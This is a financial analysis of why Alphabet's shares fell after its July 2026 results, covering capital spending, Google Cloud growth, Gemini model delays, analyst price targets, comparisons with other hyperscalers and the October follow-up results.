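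The shortage of capacity supports this view. A new data centre usually risks having too few customers, but Alphabet had customers waiting, so new machines could start earning as soon as it installed them. Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo asked on the July call whether investments made in 2027 would earn as much as earlier ones, now that shortages had made components more expensive. Pichai replied that Alphabet factored higher costs into its prices, and that existing long-term customers were renewing with "exceptional demand". Renewals are better evidence than first contracts because those customers already know what the service is worth to them, although Pichai had every reason to sound confident.

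Google Cloud also kept 54 cents of each additional dollar of revenue as operating profit. Compared with a year earlier, its revenue rose by $11.2 billion and its operating profit by $6.0 billion. Subtracting the whole increase in shared AI development and corporate costs reduces the 54 cents to 32, which is still high for a business growing this quickly.

AI may be even more valuable in Search, because Alphabet can earn more from users and advertisers it already has. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said that Gemini helped match ads to long, detailed queries, including many that Google could not previously make money from. Advertisers using Google's AI-powered campaigns got an average of 15% more sales or other results for a similar return on their spending. Pichai added that answers in AI Mode, the conversational version of Search, cost less to produce than at any time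 since AI Mode launched. Each additional percentage point of Search growth adds about $2.2 billion in annual revenue and, at Google Services' average margin, $0.9 billion in operating profit.

Unlike a company that only rents out computing, Alphabet can also move machines between its businesses. If cloud customers need less computing than expected, Search, YouTube and the teams developing Gemini can use some of the spare capacity.

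Pichai told Morgan Stanley's analyst that Alphabet was more optimistic than a year earlier. Futurum Research reported that he was more optimistic about both the size and the timing of the returns, but Pichai said nothing about when they would arrive. He said several times that it was still very early. That is encouraging about the market's potential size, but it also implies that shareholders may have a long wait.

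### The case that it won't

Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so the price customers will pay to use an old server can fall long before the server breaks. Alphabet therefore has only a few years to recover most of the money it spends on this equipment, which makes delays in earning revenue from it costly.

The table shows how much a $200 billion budget would have to earn each year to recover its cost and return 10% before tax, or 8% after a 20% tax. These amounts are after running costs such as electricity, but before depreciation. The assumptions about equipment and buildings are the same as in the depreciation estimate, except for the life of the servers.

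| Useful life of servers | Needed each year | Needed each year if everything starts a year late |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $39 billion | $43 billion |
| 5 years | $43 billion | $47 billion |
| 4 years | $49 billion | $54 billion |
| 3 years | $59 billion | $65 billion |

Alphabet's operating profit before depreciation had risen by about $46 billion a year ($38 billion of operating profit plus $8 billion of depreciation). A similar gain from a $200 billion budget would easily cover the spending if the servers lasted six years, but not if they lasted four. The $46 billion also includes all the growth in Search and YouTube, so even the six-year case is weaker than this calculation suggests.

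Prices could also fall once the shortage ends. If Google Cloud had charged 10% less in the second quarter and its costs had stayed the same, its operating profit would have been 28% lower. Long-term contracts would delay part of that loss. Rosenblatt Securities, also in Benzinga's round-up, thought the cloud business depended heavily on a sector that was becoming much more competitive than people had expected.

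Investors had seen an example of new competition three weeks before the results, when Bloomberg reported that Meta planned to sell computing power. SiliconANGLE's *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services* (2026) reported that Meta rose 8.8% that day. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI computing, fell 13.9% and 17%. Shareholders evidently expected Meta to take customers from these companies or push prices down.

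It is less clear whether the plan was also a sign of weak demand. Semafor's *Meta cashes in on its excesses* (2026) inferred that too few people were using Meta's own AI models. Even if that was true, other companies might still want Meta's chips. TechRadar's *Meta cloud computing business definitely on the table* quoted Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that companies asked almost every week to buy computing power for more than Meta had paid. Buyers don't usually offer a premium during a glut, so Meta's plan is better evidence that supply would grow than that demand had already weakened.

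### Did it matter that Google's AI models had fallen behind?

Three analysts on the July call asked whether Google could keep up with its rivals in AI models. Google's Gemini 3 outperformed all rival models in late 2025 and prompted OpenAI to declare an internal emergency, according to Nolan (2026) in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. But by the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had released much stronger models.

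Google had planned to respond with Gemini 3.5 Pro. At the company's developer conference in May, Pichai promised it for June, but Google missed that date and another in mid-July. On 22 July he said Google was still testing it. In the meantime, Google had released several smaller Flash models, which are cheaper and faster but less capable. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Google had discarded versions of 3.5 Pro because they improved too little on Flash.

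The main weakness was coding, especially by AI agents that write and test software with little supervision. Engineers at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, told Nolan that the company had given coding too little priority in 2025 while it concentrated on protecting Search and competing with ChatGPT. Pichai acknowledged the gap on the call. The gap mattered commercially because many other AI products, including agents for office work, were now built on coding tools.

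Google was also losing well-known researchers. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, left for Anthropic. Current and former employees told Axios that poor morale was contributing to the delays (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026). Google disputed this, saying that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job there accepted.

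A falling share price could make the problem worse, because Google pays its employees partly in shares. In a note quoted by Benzinga, Needham's analyst argued that Alphabet could keep neither its investors nor its talent unless the share price rose.

All of this was public before 22 July. Six days earlier, Reuters had relayed a Bloomberg report on the delay and the coding problems, and the departures were already known. Concern about the models may have made investors less willing to trust Alphabet with a larger budget, but it can't easily explain a sudden fall on its own.

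Even if Google's models are weaker than its rivals', its data centres could still earn a good return, because Google Cloud can rent the same machines to those rivals. SemiAnalysis took this argument furthest in August. It put the chance of Google producing another leading model at practically zero, and expected Google Cloud to grow faster as a result, because DeepMind would compete with it less successfully for chips. It estimated Gemini's revenue at an annual rate of $12 billion, and expected Google Cloud to be earning more than $73 billion a year from other companies' AI work by the end of 2027, in addition to $120 billion of TPU sales.

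Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, made a milder version of the same argument to Nolan. Hill-Smith said that OpenAI and Anthropic depended on having the best models, whereas Google could do very well without them because it also had its own chips, cloud business and applications.

But selling to rivals makes Google Cloud more dependent on a few AI companies, above all Anthropic, and they can take their business elsewhere when their contracts end. Google would also get less from its own AI research if its models turned out poorly. Pichai had said that developing the most advanced models got priority for the company's computing power, so in that case some of its most valuable capacity would have earned little.

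On 5 August Google announced that Demis Hassabis was stepping down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman, and chief scientist Jeff Dean left the company. Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro. Instead, it unveiled Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first only for a small group of cybersecurity partners. By Google's account, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several tests (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Bloomberg found that some employees were disappointed with it, but Google denied this.

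By November, Google had largely caught up. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked the model third overall, behind one model each from OpenAI and Anthropic, and level with Anthropic's best models in coding.

| Model | Coding agent score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $12.61 |
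| Claude Fable 5.2 | 58 | $15.47 |

SemiAnalysis had been far too pessimistic about the models. Investors could not have known that in July, and their concern was reasonable. But the recovery took only about four months, so one day's ranking of AI models is a poor basis for valuing data centres that will operate for decades.

### What analysts did with their forecasts and price targets

Kataria compared consensus forecasts from before and after the results and found that analysts had raised them for both the cloud business and spending.

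| Change in consensus | Third quarter of 2026 | Full year 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | +2.2% | +2% |
| Google Cloud revenue | +10.9% | +9.3% |
| Google Cloud operating profit | +17.7% | +15.5% |
| Capex | +11.3% | +7.5% |

The new consensus for 2026 capex works out at about $202 billion, slightly above the midpoint of Alphabet's range. Analysts slightly lowered their forecasts of the total operating margin, even though they expected cloud profit to be much higher.

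A *price target* is an analyst's estimate of what a share should be worth, usually in twelve months. Roytburg counted at least six firms that lowered their targets and wrote that only Barclays raised its target, but Newsquawk's *Sell-side on Alphabet (GOOGL) post-earnings* shows that Pivotal Research did too. The table combines the two reports, which together name six firms that cut their targets.

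| Firm | Old target | New target | Above the 23 July close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal Research | $470 | $475 | 50% |
| Citi | $447 | $447 | 41% |
| Wedbush | $445 | $445 | 40% |
| Barclays | $405 | $425 | 34% |
| Wells Fargo | $418 | $411 | 29% |
| Morgan Stanley | $415 | $400 | 26% |
| Oppenheimer | $445 | $400 | 26% |
| Piper Sandler | – | $395 | 24% |
| UBS | – | $379 | 19% |
| D.A. Davidson | – | $350 | 10% |

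For the seven firms with both figures, the average price target fell 1.4%, from $435 to $429, while the shares fell 7.1%. Including the other three firms would make the average cut larger. UBS, for example, had set a target of $410 earlier in the year, according to *UBS raises Alphabet stock price target on GenAI monetization progress*. Even so, analysts as a group changed their valuations much less than the market did.

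That doesn't prove the market was wrong, because analysts at banks and brokers usually set targets above the current price and tend to adjust them gradually. Their reasons are more informative than their targets. Oppenheimer, which made the largest cut among those seven firms, cited lower margins at Google Services and higher financing costs. Wells Fargo supported the investments but expected them to hurt margins and returns in the near term. Barclays described an "explosion" in spending but still raised its target because revenue was growing strongly in most of the business.

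Morgan Stanley's view shows how a valuation can fall despite good news about returns. The bank thought the cloud results showed a return on AI spending and that the opportunities were growing. But it expected earnings per share to be about 5% lower, because investment costs would rise faster than revenue. It wanted to see new products and have a clearer view of 2028.

### How an analyst can cut a target and call the fall an overreaction

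Many analysts calculate a price target by multiplying expected earnings per share by a number that reflects how quickly those earnings should grow and how risky they are. Suppose an analyst expects Alphabet to earn $14.00 a share next year and thinks the shares should be worth 27 times that. The target is $378, 10% above the closing price of $342.09 before the results.

After the results, the analyst lowers the earnings forecast by 5%, to $13.30, and keeps the multiple at 27, which lowers the target to $359. But the shares have fallen to $317.69, so the target is now 13% above the price. The analyst thinks Alphabet is worth less than before but its shares are a better buy.

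Luria's judgement was similar, although he was more concerned about the shares' valuation than about Alphabet's spending. He told Roytburg that when the shares were near $400 earlier in the year, investors were valuing Alphabet "as if it was the only winner" in AI. That price seemed too high to him because he expected Microsoft and Amazon to profit from supplying computing power as well. At about $320, he thought the shares were priced for one of several winners. His $350 target was among the lowest on Wall Street but still 10% above the market price.

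Dave Sekera, Morningstar's chief US market strategist, also thought investors had sold too readily, but he understood why they wanted more evidence. In Morningstar's *How Alphabet Is Building an End-to-End AI Business* (2026), he said investors had once rewarded technology companies for spending as much as possible on AI, but now wanted to know how the companies would earn the money back. He called the large cloud companies "a show-me story" and expected Alphabet's free cash flow to be negative in 2026 and 2027.

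### Where the two sides really differ

Both sides accepted that demand for AI computing was strong in July 2026. They disagreed mainly about what would happen after Alphabet built enough capacity to meet it.

| Question | Favourable view | Doubtful view | Figure that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much will Alphabet have to spend? | Capex rises, but more slowly than profit | Each year needs a much larger budget | Capex guidance for 2027 |
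| How long will servers earn money? | Six years or more | Four years or less | The price of renting four-year-old chips |
| Will prices hold when supply catches up? | Customers renew on good terms | More sellers force prices down | Google Cloud's margin without TPU sales |
| How much does AI add to Search? | Much of the recent growth | Little that would not have happened anyway | Search growth from the third quarter |

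Forecasts for 2027 capex varied widely. Benzinga reported that Guggenheim Securities expected nearly $350 billion, compared with a consensus of $265 billion. The gap of about $85 billion is more than five times the increase Alphabet announced in July. If servers last six years, Alphabet would need to earn about $51 billion a year before depreciation on a $265 billion budget to return 8% after tax, and about $68 billion on a $350 billion budget. The first figure is slightly above the $46 billion Alphabet had just added in a year, and the second is nearly 50% above that $46 billion. Some of the new machines will replace old ones, however, so part of those earnings would only maintain existing profit.

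From the third quarter, AI-assisted results in Search would be compared with a stronger period, because Search growth had begun to accelerate in the same quarter of 2025. Continued growth near 17% would then support the favourable view, although advertising also depends on the economy.

Google Cloud's profit may become harder to interpret in 2027, when Alphabet expects most of the revenue from its existing TPU sales contracts. Customers pay for those machines, so investors could learn little from a large profit on them about whether Alphabet's own data centres were earning a return. SemiAnalysis expected TPU systems to earn operating margins in the low 30s percent, close to those of the rest of the cloud business, so the overall margin might barely change. Investors would need separate figures for the two businesses, but when Michael Nathanson of MoffettNathanson asked about TPU margins on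 the call, Ashkenazi replied that Alphabet did not publish margins for individual products.

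## Why had investors accepted earlier increases?

Alphabet had announced higher spending with each of its four previous quarterly results, and its shares had never fallen by more than about half a percent the next day.

| Results | Capex guidance before | Capex guidance after | Cloud growth | Free cash flow in the quarter | Shares the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $75 billion for 2025 | $85 billion | 32% | $5.3 billion | about +1% |
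| October 2025 | $85 billion for 2025 | $91–93 billion | 34% | $24.5 billion | about +2.5% |
| February 2026 | none for 2026 | $175–185 billion | 48% | $24.6 billion | about −0.5% |
| April 2026 | $175–185 billion | $180–190 billion | 63% | $10.1 billion | +5% or more |
| July 2026 | $180–190 billion | $195–205 billion | 82% | −$5.9 billion | −7.1% |

Alphabet first published its 2026 capital spending plan in February, so the July increase was the second. Reports that call it the third seem to count the original plan. The figure for April's share price gain is approximate because *3 of 4 Mag 7 Tech Giants Slumped on CapEx Concerns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the shares jumped nearly 4% on the results and "another 5%" in trading the next day. If the second gain came on top of the first, the total was about 9%.

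Alphabet raised its capex plan by 13% in July 2025, compared with 8% a year later, and gave much the same reason both times. On Alphabet's *2025 Q2 Earnings Call* (2025), Ashkenazi cited extra servers, the timing of deliveries and faster construction of data centres. She also warned that capex would rise again in 2026. Webster reported in *Tesla, Alphabet stocks slide 1% on Q2 earnings releases* that the shares fell 1.6% after hours. They recovered and ended the next day higher.

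Alphabet could easily afford that plan. The $85 billion equalled 64% of its operating cash flow over the previous twelve months, and the company was still buying back shares. Debra Aho Williamson of the research firm Sonata Insights, quoted in InnovationAus' *Big Tech are breaking the bank on AI, but investors love it*, said that strong core businesses would give the big spenders more time with investors. But Axios' *Tech giants ramp up spending as AI starts to deliver* (2025) already saw signs that investors' patience was "not infinite", and Tech Brew (2025) reported that talk of an AI bubble had grown to "a dull roar" by October.

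Alphabet's shares barely moved in February, even though the spending surprise was much larger than in July. The company planned to spend about twice as much in 2026 as it had in 2025, and the midpoint of its range was roughly $60 billion above analysts' forecasts, compared with a surprise of $12–13 billion in July. A large spending surprise was therefore not enough by itself to cause a large fall. In February, cloud growth had just jumped from 34% to 48%, and free cash flow was still close to $25 billion a quarter.

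### What changed between April and July 2026

| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the midpoint of 2026 capex | $5 billion (3%) | $15 billion (8%) |
| Reason given | Including investment related to Intersect | New capacity arriving faster |
| Expected capex in 2027 | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |
| Cloud growth | 63%, up from 48% | 82%, up from 63% |
| Cloud backlog | Nearly doubled in a quarter | Grew 11% in a quarter |
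| Operating margin | 36.1% | 34.0% |
| Free cash flow | $10.1 billion | −$5.9 billion |
| Shares sold since the previous results | None | $49.6 billion |

Alphabet raised its capital spending range in April to include spending connected with Intersect, the energy developer it had finished buying in March, so investors learned little from the increase about whether it wanted more data centres than before. They did learn that cloud customers had signed contracts for a very large amount of future work. In *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending* (Gerut, 2026), Melissa Otto of S&P Global called the cloud results a "meaningful beat" and thought Google might be taking customers from its competitors.

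The 82% cloud growth reported in July overstates the improvement since April because it includes a little over $1 billion of revenue from TPU systems. Without that revenue, growth accelerated by 10 or 11 percentage points, compared with 15 in April. The backlog grew by $52 billion, far less than in the previous quarter. In April, investors had weighed a smaller increase in spending against a much larger increase in contracted revenue.

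Free cash flow had also turned negative. Some of the drop since April was seasonal, because in the second quarter Alphabet makes federal tax payments for both the first and second quarters. Investors could also have anticipated the negative figure, because since February Alphabet's 2026 capital spending plan had exceeded its operating cash flow for the past year. In April, the midpoint of the plan was $185 billion, and operating cash flow was $174.4 billion. But many investors may have paid little attention to this until Alphabet reported negative free cash flow.

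The other changes happened before the July results. Alphabet had sold shares in June. Its share price had fallen 16% from a record of about $407, according to the broker XTB, to $342.09 at the close on 22 July. Investors had also become more worried about AI spending in general.

Comparing two dates can't show how much each of these changes mattered, since each would have made investors less willing to accept an increase. But investors already knew about the share sale, the shares' earlier high and the change in mood, so those can only help explain why they reacted so strongly to the news on 22 July. Of the new information, the spending plan probably mattered more than the negative free cash flow, because the shares seem to have risen slightly in after-hours trading before Ashkenazi announced the plan.

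Investors' mood also began to change earlier than Alphabet's two results suggest. Meta raised its 2026 capital spending range by $10 billion in April, and its shares fell 10% the next day even though its profit beat forecasts. When an analyst asked what signs would show that Meta's AI investment was on track for a good return, Zuckerberg called it "a very technical question", Gerut reported. Tech Brew's *Big tech's AI spending problem is getting bigger* (2026) noted that all four hyperscalers had raised their spending plans and that investors had rewarded only Alphabet.

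Axios' *As AI spending surges, investors say* (2026) concluded that investors wanted to see AI spending show up in revenue, as it had at Alphabet and Microsoft. Noah Weisberger of BCA Research doubted that they would wait more than a year for that revenue, according to Wealth Professional's *What happened on Big Tech earnings night?* Alphabet seemed to have met investors' condition in April and, by the same standard, met it again in July, which makes the fall in its shares harder to explain.

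### How investors treated Microsoft, Meta and Amazon a week later

The other three hyperscalers reported on 29 and 30 July. They are a better comparison than Alphabet's past because investors judged all four within nine days, during which the general mood changed little.

| | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex plan before | $180–190 billion | $190 billion | $125–145 billion | $200 billion |
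| Capex plan after | $195–205 billion | Unchanged | $130–145 billion | $220 billion |
| Free cash flow in the quarter | −$5.9 billion | Positive | $0.8 billion | −$7.7 billion |
| Cloud growth | 82% | 43% | – | 37% |
| Cloud growth a quarter earlier | 63% | 40% | – | 28% |
| Profit compared with forecasts | Roughly equal | Above | Below | Above |
| Shares the next day | −7.1% | +15.5% | −8% | +15.3% |

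Amazon is the strongest evidence that investors didn't dislike spending in general. It raised its plan by $20 billion, a larger increase than Alphabet's in both dollars and percentage terms. Its reason was also worse, because the extra money would buy little or no extra computing power. Gerut (2026), in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, reported that the increase was due to more expensive memory chips. Chief executive Andy Jassy said Amazon would probably still be short of capacity in 2027.

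Amazon also spent more cash than it generated in the second quarter, with $45.4 billion coming in from operations and $54.2 billion going to property and equipment (Amazon, 2026). Its free cash flow over the previous twelve months was negative $7.6 billion, while Alphabet's was positive $53.3 billion. Amazon had raised $67 billion of long-term debt in the first half of the year. An investor who sold Alphabet only because it spent more cash than it generated would have had the same reason to sell Amazon.

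Microsoft imperfectly fits the idea that investors disliked higher spending. Choe (2026), in *Microsoft’s best day in markets since 2008*, thought investors may have cared as much about the absence of a big spending increase as about the strong profit. But Microsoft expected to spend more than $50 billion in the following quarter, according to Nusca (2026), in *The limits to Meta’s AI ambitions*. Microsoft also planned to assume its data centre buildings would last 25 years instead of 15, which would lower its reported capex.

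Assuming a longer life for buildings probably lowers Microsoft's reported capex because the company counts some leases as capex. Accountants treat a lease that covers most of a building's useful life much like a purchase. A 15-year lease covers the whole life of a building that lasts 15 years, but only 60% of one that lasts 25, so the company can record the rent as a running cost instead. UBS's *Tech earnings point to a broader AI trade* also said that some of Microsoft's capital expenditure would move to operating costs. Microsoft's unchanged plan may therefore involve more building than the total suggests.

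Meta made the smallest increase of the three companies that raised their plans. It lifted only the bottom of its range, which moved the midpoint up by 2%. But Meta (2026) reported that its costs had grown by 55% while revenue grew by 28%, and that operating profit had fallen by 8%. Without legal charges and severance pay, operating profit would have risen by about 9%, although the operating margin would still have fallen from 43% to 37%.

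Meta was using up its cash faster than its small positive free cash flow suggests. Its guidance implied capex of $39–47 billion in each of the next two quarters, Nusca reported, compared with operating cash flow of about $32 billion. Meta also had no established cloud business, so it had no separate line of revenue to show investors what its machines were earning.

Profit relative to forecasts fits the four share-price reactions better than spending or cash flow does. Microsoft and Amazon earned more than analysts expected, and their shares rose sharply. Meta earned less than expected, and its shares fell. Alphabet's operating profit matched forecasts, but its adjusted earnings were slightly below them. *Amazon postQ* (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026) found that Amazon's revenue and operating profit both beat the consensus, so its good result did not depend on its $53.4 billion gain, which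 came mainly from its stake in Anthropic.

Alphabet's profit shortfall was too small to justify a 7% fall directly, but profit above forecasts might have reassured investors that the spending was paying off. Alphabet's total profit gave them no such reassurance, although Google Cloud's did. The pattern does not always hold, since Meta beat profit forecasts in April and its shares still fell 10%. Four companies are also too few to rule out coincidence.

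Amazon may also have explained its returns better than Alphabet did. Briefing.com's *Story Stocks* highlighted Amazon management's detailed account of its return on investment, including the claim that a server pays for itself in under three years. If servers last six years, that leaves at least three years of profit. On Alphabet's call, Ashkenazi had said only that the company would keep investing while it saw attractive returns. Wettemann, an analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), said that hyperscalers that failed to show a return in the form of "real AI growth" were suffering. That describes Meta well, but it is hard to apply to Alphabet, whose cloud revenue had just grown by 82%.

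Investors' expectations also differed. Before these results, Microsoft's shares had fallen 21% in 2026 and Amazon's had barely changed, according to Wittenstein and Vlastelica. Investors regarded Alphabet as the group's biggest AI winner, so strong cloud growth was less surprising from Alphabet than from Amazon. Alphabet also reported first, so investors had been expecting Amazon's increase for a week when it was announced, and Amazon's shares had already fallen 4.6% on 23 July. That loss was much smaller than the later gain, so lower expectations can explain only part of Amazon's rise.

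The Daily Upside's *Booming AWS Revenue Shields Amazon From Meta-Sized Backlash* presented Amazon's results as a sign that AI spending could earn a return. Alphabet's shareholders seem to have drawn the same conclusion about their own company. Alphabet rose 6.9% on 31 July, the day Amazon jumped (Couto, 2026, *US Stocks Close Higher on Tech Gains*). The S&P 500 rose 0.7% that day, so Alphabet's abnormal return was about 6.1%, assuming a beta of 1.2. That is slightly larger in size than the −5.7% of 23 July, though Alphabet had published no new results. Some of the original fall therefore probably reflected doubt about whether AI spending pays off for any hyperscaler, a doubt that another company's results could reduce.

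### From the spenders to chipmakers and Apple

For much of 2026, investors had preferred the companies receiving AI spending to those doing the spending. The main index of chip companies rose 101% in the first half of the year, while the Magnificent Seven were down 3.7% for the year after their losses on 23 July. Jason Lemire of Bold Wealth Partners told Wittenstein and Vlastelica that investors had become "obsessed" with capex, and that they had once wanted as much of it as possible but now preferred less.

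Investors have reason to prefer chipmakers if the hyperscalers are overpaying, because money that Alphabet wastes on servers is still revenue for its suppliers. But that preference can't explain July, when the chip index also fell, losing 17% by the 24th. Lemire argued that chipmakers' exceptional profit margins, especially those of memory makers, could not last. Investors also worried that the hyperscalers might eventually have to spend less. UBS expected the hyperscalers' combined capex to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, and thought this made it more likely that AI spending would be lower in 2028 than in 2027.

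Apple offered a way to avoid both risks. It had spent little on AI data centres and used other companies' models in its products. Its shares had risen 15% in July by the time Wittenstein and Vlastelica wrote, and 23% since the start of the year, contributing more than any other company to the S&P 500's gain. Then on 31 July they fell 7.4% because the AI boom was making components scarce and Apple's revenue forecast was disappointing, according to *Stocks finish wild month with Amazon rising, Apple sinking* (Choe, 2026).

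Chip shares moved so sharply that it is risky to infer investors' settled opinion from any one day. The memory maker Micron rose 18.4% on 30 July and fell 5.9% on 31 July. South Korea's main share index, which depends heavily on two chipmakers, had its best day ever on 31 July but still lost 22% over the month. By late July, the chip index had moved by at least 5% on 17 days that year, while the S&P 500 had not done so at all.

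Investors' opinions of individual hyperscalers also changed quickly. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that in January, Microsoft's shares had their worst day in years after its results, while Meta's rose sharply. Six months later, the reactions were reversed. Investors had become more selective, but they had not settled on which companies to trust with the money.

### What finance research says about spending announcements

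In 1985, John McConnell and Chris Muscarella published a study of several hundred capital spending announcements made by American companies between 1975 and 1981. When an industrial company raised its planned spending, its shares typically gained about 1% more than expected over two days, and when it cut its plans, its shares fell. Shareholders evidently assumed that managers would usually invest in projects worth more than they cost.

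Shares of electricity companies and other utilities, by contrast, hardly reacted. One explanation is that regulators set prices to give a utility only a fair return on its investment, so extra spending neither creates nor destroys much value. Some commentators were comparing hyperscalers to utilities in July 2026, but if investors had merely come to see Alphabet as a utility, the extra $15 billion should have had little effect on its shares. The fall implies that they expected some of Alphabet's spending to earn less than a fair return.

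Oil companies are a closer match. McConnell and Muscarella found that oil companies' shares tended to fall when the companies announced more spending on exploration. Michael Jensen used that result as evidence in his 1986 essay *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow*. He argued that managers like to run bigger companies, so if they have more cash than good projects, they may spend it on bad ones instead of returning it to shareholders. Oil companies grew rich as oil prices rose in the 1970s, and many kept exploring when it would have been cheaper to buy another company's reserves.

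Jensen defined free cash flow differently from Alphabet, as the cash left after a company has paid for every project worth more than it costs. A cash flow statement doesn't show this amount. By his definition, Alphabet's negative figure could mean either that it had many good projects or that it was wasting money on bad ones.

Under his theory, investors also have less reason to worry when a company runs short of cash. A company that needs outside money has to persuade lenders and new shareholders that its plans are sound, and regular interest payments leave its managers with less to waste. By that reasoning, Alphabet was more at risk of careless spending in 2025, when it could finance everything itself, than in July 2026. This outside discipline was still fairly weak, because Alphabet had $155 billion of cash and bonds, and its founders' special voting shares make a hostile takeover practically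 impossible.

In their 2004 paper, *Capital Investments and Stock Returns*, Sheridan Titman, John Wei and Feixue Xie studied American companies from 1973 to 1996 to see how shares perform in the years after a company invests heavily. They divided each company's capital spending by its sales and compared the result with its average over the previous three years. Shares in the companies with the largest increases later returned roughly 2 percentage points a year less than shares in those with the smallest, after allowing for company size and other characteristics.

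The effect was stronger at companies with high cash flow and little debt, whose managers had more freedom to spend. The three economists suggested that investors had been too slow to recognise wasteful spending. That could help explain why Alphabet's shareholders accepted its earlier increases. Its capital spending rose from 23% of revenue in the second quarter of 2025 to 37% a year later, and in 2025 it had plenty of cash and little debt.

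But the study describes a small average difference that builds up over years, so it can't predict a 7% fall in a day or show that Alphabet's spending was wasteful. Other economists have explained the lower returns without assuming waste. When investors accept a lower return, more projects become worthwhile, so companies invest more. Their shares would then earn less even if every project went as planned.

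## What did the results of October 2026 show about the worry in July?

By mid-September, Alphabet's shares had regained everything they lost on 23 July. They traded at $349.39 on 14 September (Bannon, 2026, *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOGL) Shares Up 3.2%*) and were still above their level before the July fall on 19 October (Wallace, 2026, *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOGL) Stock Jumps 1.1%*). But they had lost most of the recovery by the time Alphabet reported its third-quarter results on 28 October.

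| Class A shares | Price | Compared with 22 July |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July, close | $342.09 | – |
| 23 July, close | $317.69 | −7.1% |
| 14 September, during trading | $349.39 | +2.1% |
| 16 October, close | $340.59 | −0.4% |
| 19 October, during trading | $344.18 | +0.6% |
| 28 October, close | about $325 | −5% |

The class C shares fell quickly before the results, from $340.16 at the close on 19 October (Walen, 2026) to $320.76 three days later (Bannon, 2026). Both articles are titled *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOG) Stock Falls 1.1%*. Interest rates may have contributed to the fall. AP's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) noted that the yield on ten-year government bonds had topped 5.30% earlier in October, its highest since 2002, and that expensive borrowing was putting pressure on data-centre spending.

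The recovery was modest even at its best. The S&P 500 set a record in October, so shareholders who had only got back to July's price had done worse than the market. People who bought at $355.20 in the June share sale were still losing money when the shares were at $349.39.

### Which of July's worries came true?

Alphabet's third-quarter revenue was $127.6 billion, up 25% from a year earlier and about 0.3% below the average forecast. Google Cloud did much better than the company as a whole.

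| Worry in July | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud growth will slow | 82% | 103% |
| The cloud margin will fall | 35.6% | 36.2% |
| The company's margin will fall | 34.0% | 31.8% |
| Free cash flow will get worse | −$5.9 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Capex will rise a lot in 2027 | "Significantly", no figure | "Significantly", no figure |

Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion. Analysts had expected $28.8 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026). Sales of TPU systems may again have helped. But the rest of the cloud business grew faster than before unless those sales reached about $4.4 billion, around four times what press reports suggested for the second quarter.

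Mark Shmulik of Bernstein wrote that institutional investors had been hoping for growth of over 115%, which would have meant nearly $2 billion more revenue. A result can therefore beat the published consensus and still disappoint the largest shareholders, who may expect more.

The cloud margin held up too, rising slightly. Investors had worried that it peaked in the second quarter, according to Melissa Otto of S&P Global, quoted in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). The margin's hardest test was still to come, because Google did not start paying SpaceX the full $920 million a month for rented computing power until October.

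Alphabet's overall margin fell by more than the "modest" amount Ashkenazi had warned of in July. Google Cloud's operating profit rose from $8.8 billion in the second quarter to $11.1 billion in the third, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), but the company's total slipped from $40.8 billion to $40.6 billion. Everything else, including Search, YouTube and shared AI development, therefore earned about $2.5 billion less than in the second quarter. Legal costs don't seem to explain the drop. Alphabet's quarterly filing includes a $1.0 billion charge for two European fines in the third quarter, but the second quarter included a larger charge, $1.5 billion of damages in the Swedish lawsuit.

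The worry about cash proved correct, although the free cash flow figure exaggerates how much Alphabet's cash position worsened. *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports operating cash flow of $42.3 billion and capex of $51.4 billion, which puts free cash flow at minus $9.1 billion. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) cites the filing as showing that Alphabet had paid a $5.2 billion European fine over its Android phone software. If that payment fell in the third quarter, free cash flow would have been about minus $3.9 billion without it.

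Operating cash flow itself was more worrying. It fell by 13% from about $48.5 billion a year earlier, while revenue rose by a quarter. Without the fine, it would have fallen by about 2%. Alphabet needed operating cash flow to grow, as it had in the first half of the year, to pay for its plans.

The fourth quarter was likely to use even more cash. Alphabet had spent $132 billion on capital spending in nine months and confirmed its guidance of $195–205 billion for the year, which left $63–73 billion for the last three months. If operating cash flow returned to its year-earlier level of roughly $52 billion, free cash flow would be between minus $11 billion and minus $21 billion.

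### Is $300 billion for 2027 Alphabet's own figure?

Gerut wrote that Alphabet's capex was expected to rise to $300 billion in 2027. This figure is almost certainly not company guidance, though a reader could easily take it that way because it comes straight after a statement that Alphabet had confirmed its 2026 forecast. Huamani (2026) reported in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* that Ashkenazi said only that capex would "increase significantly" and that she would explain further on the fourth-quarter call.

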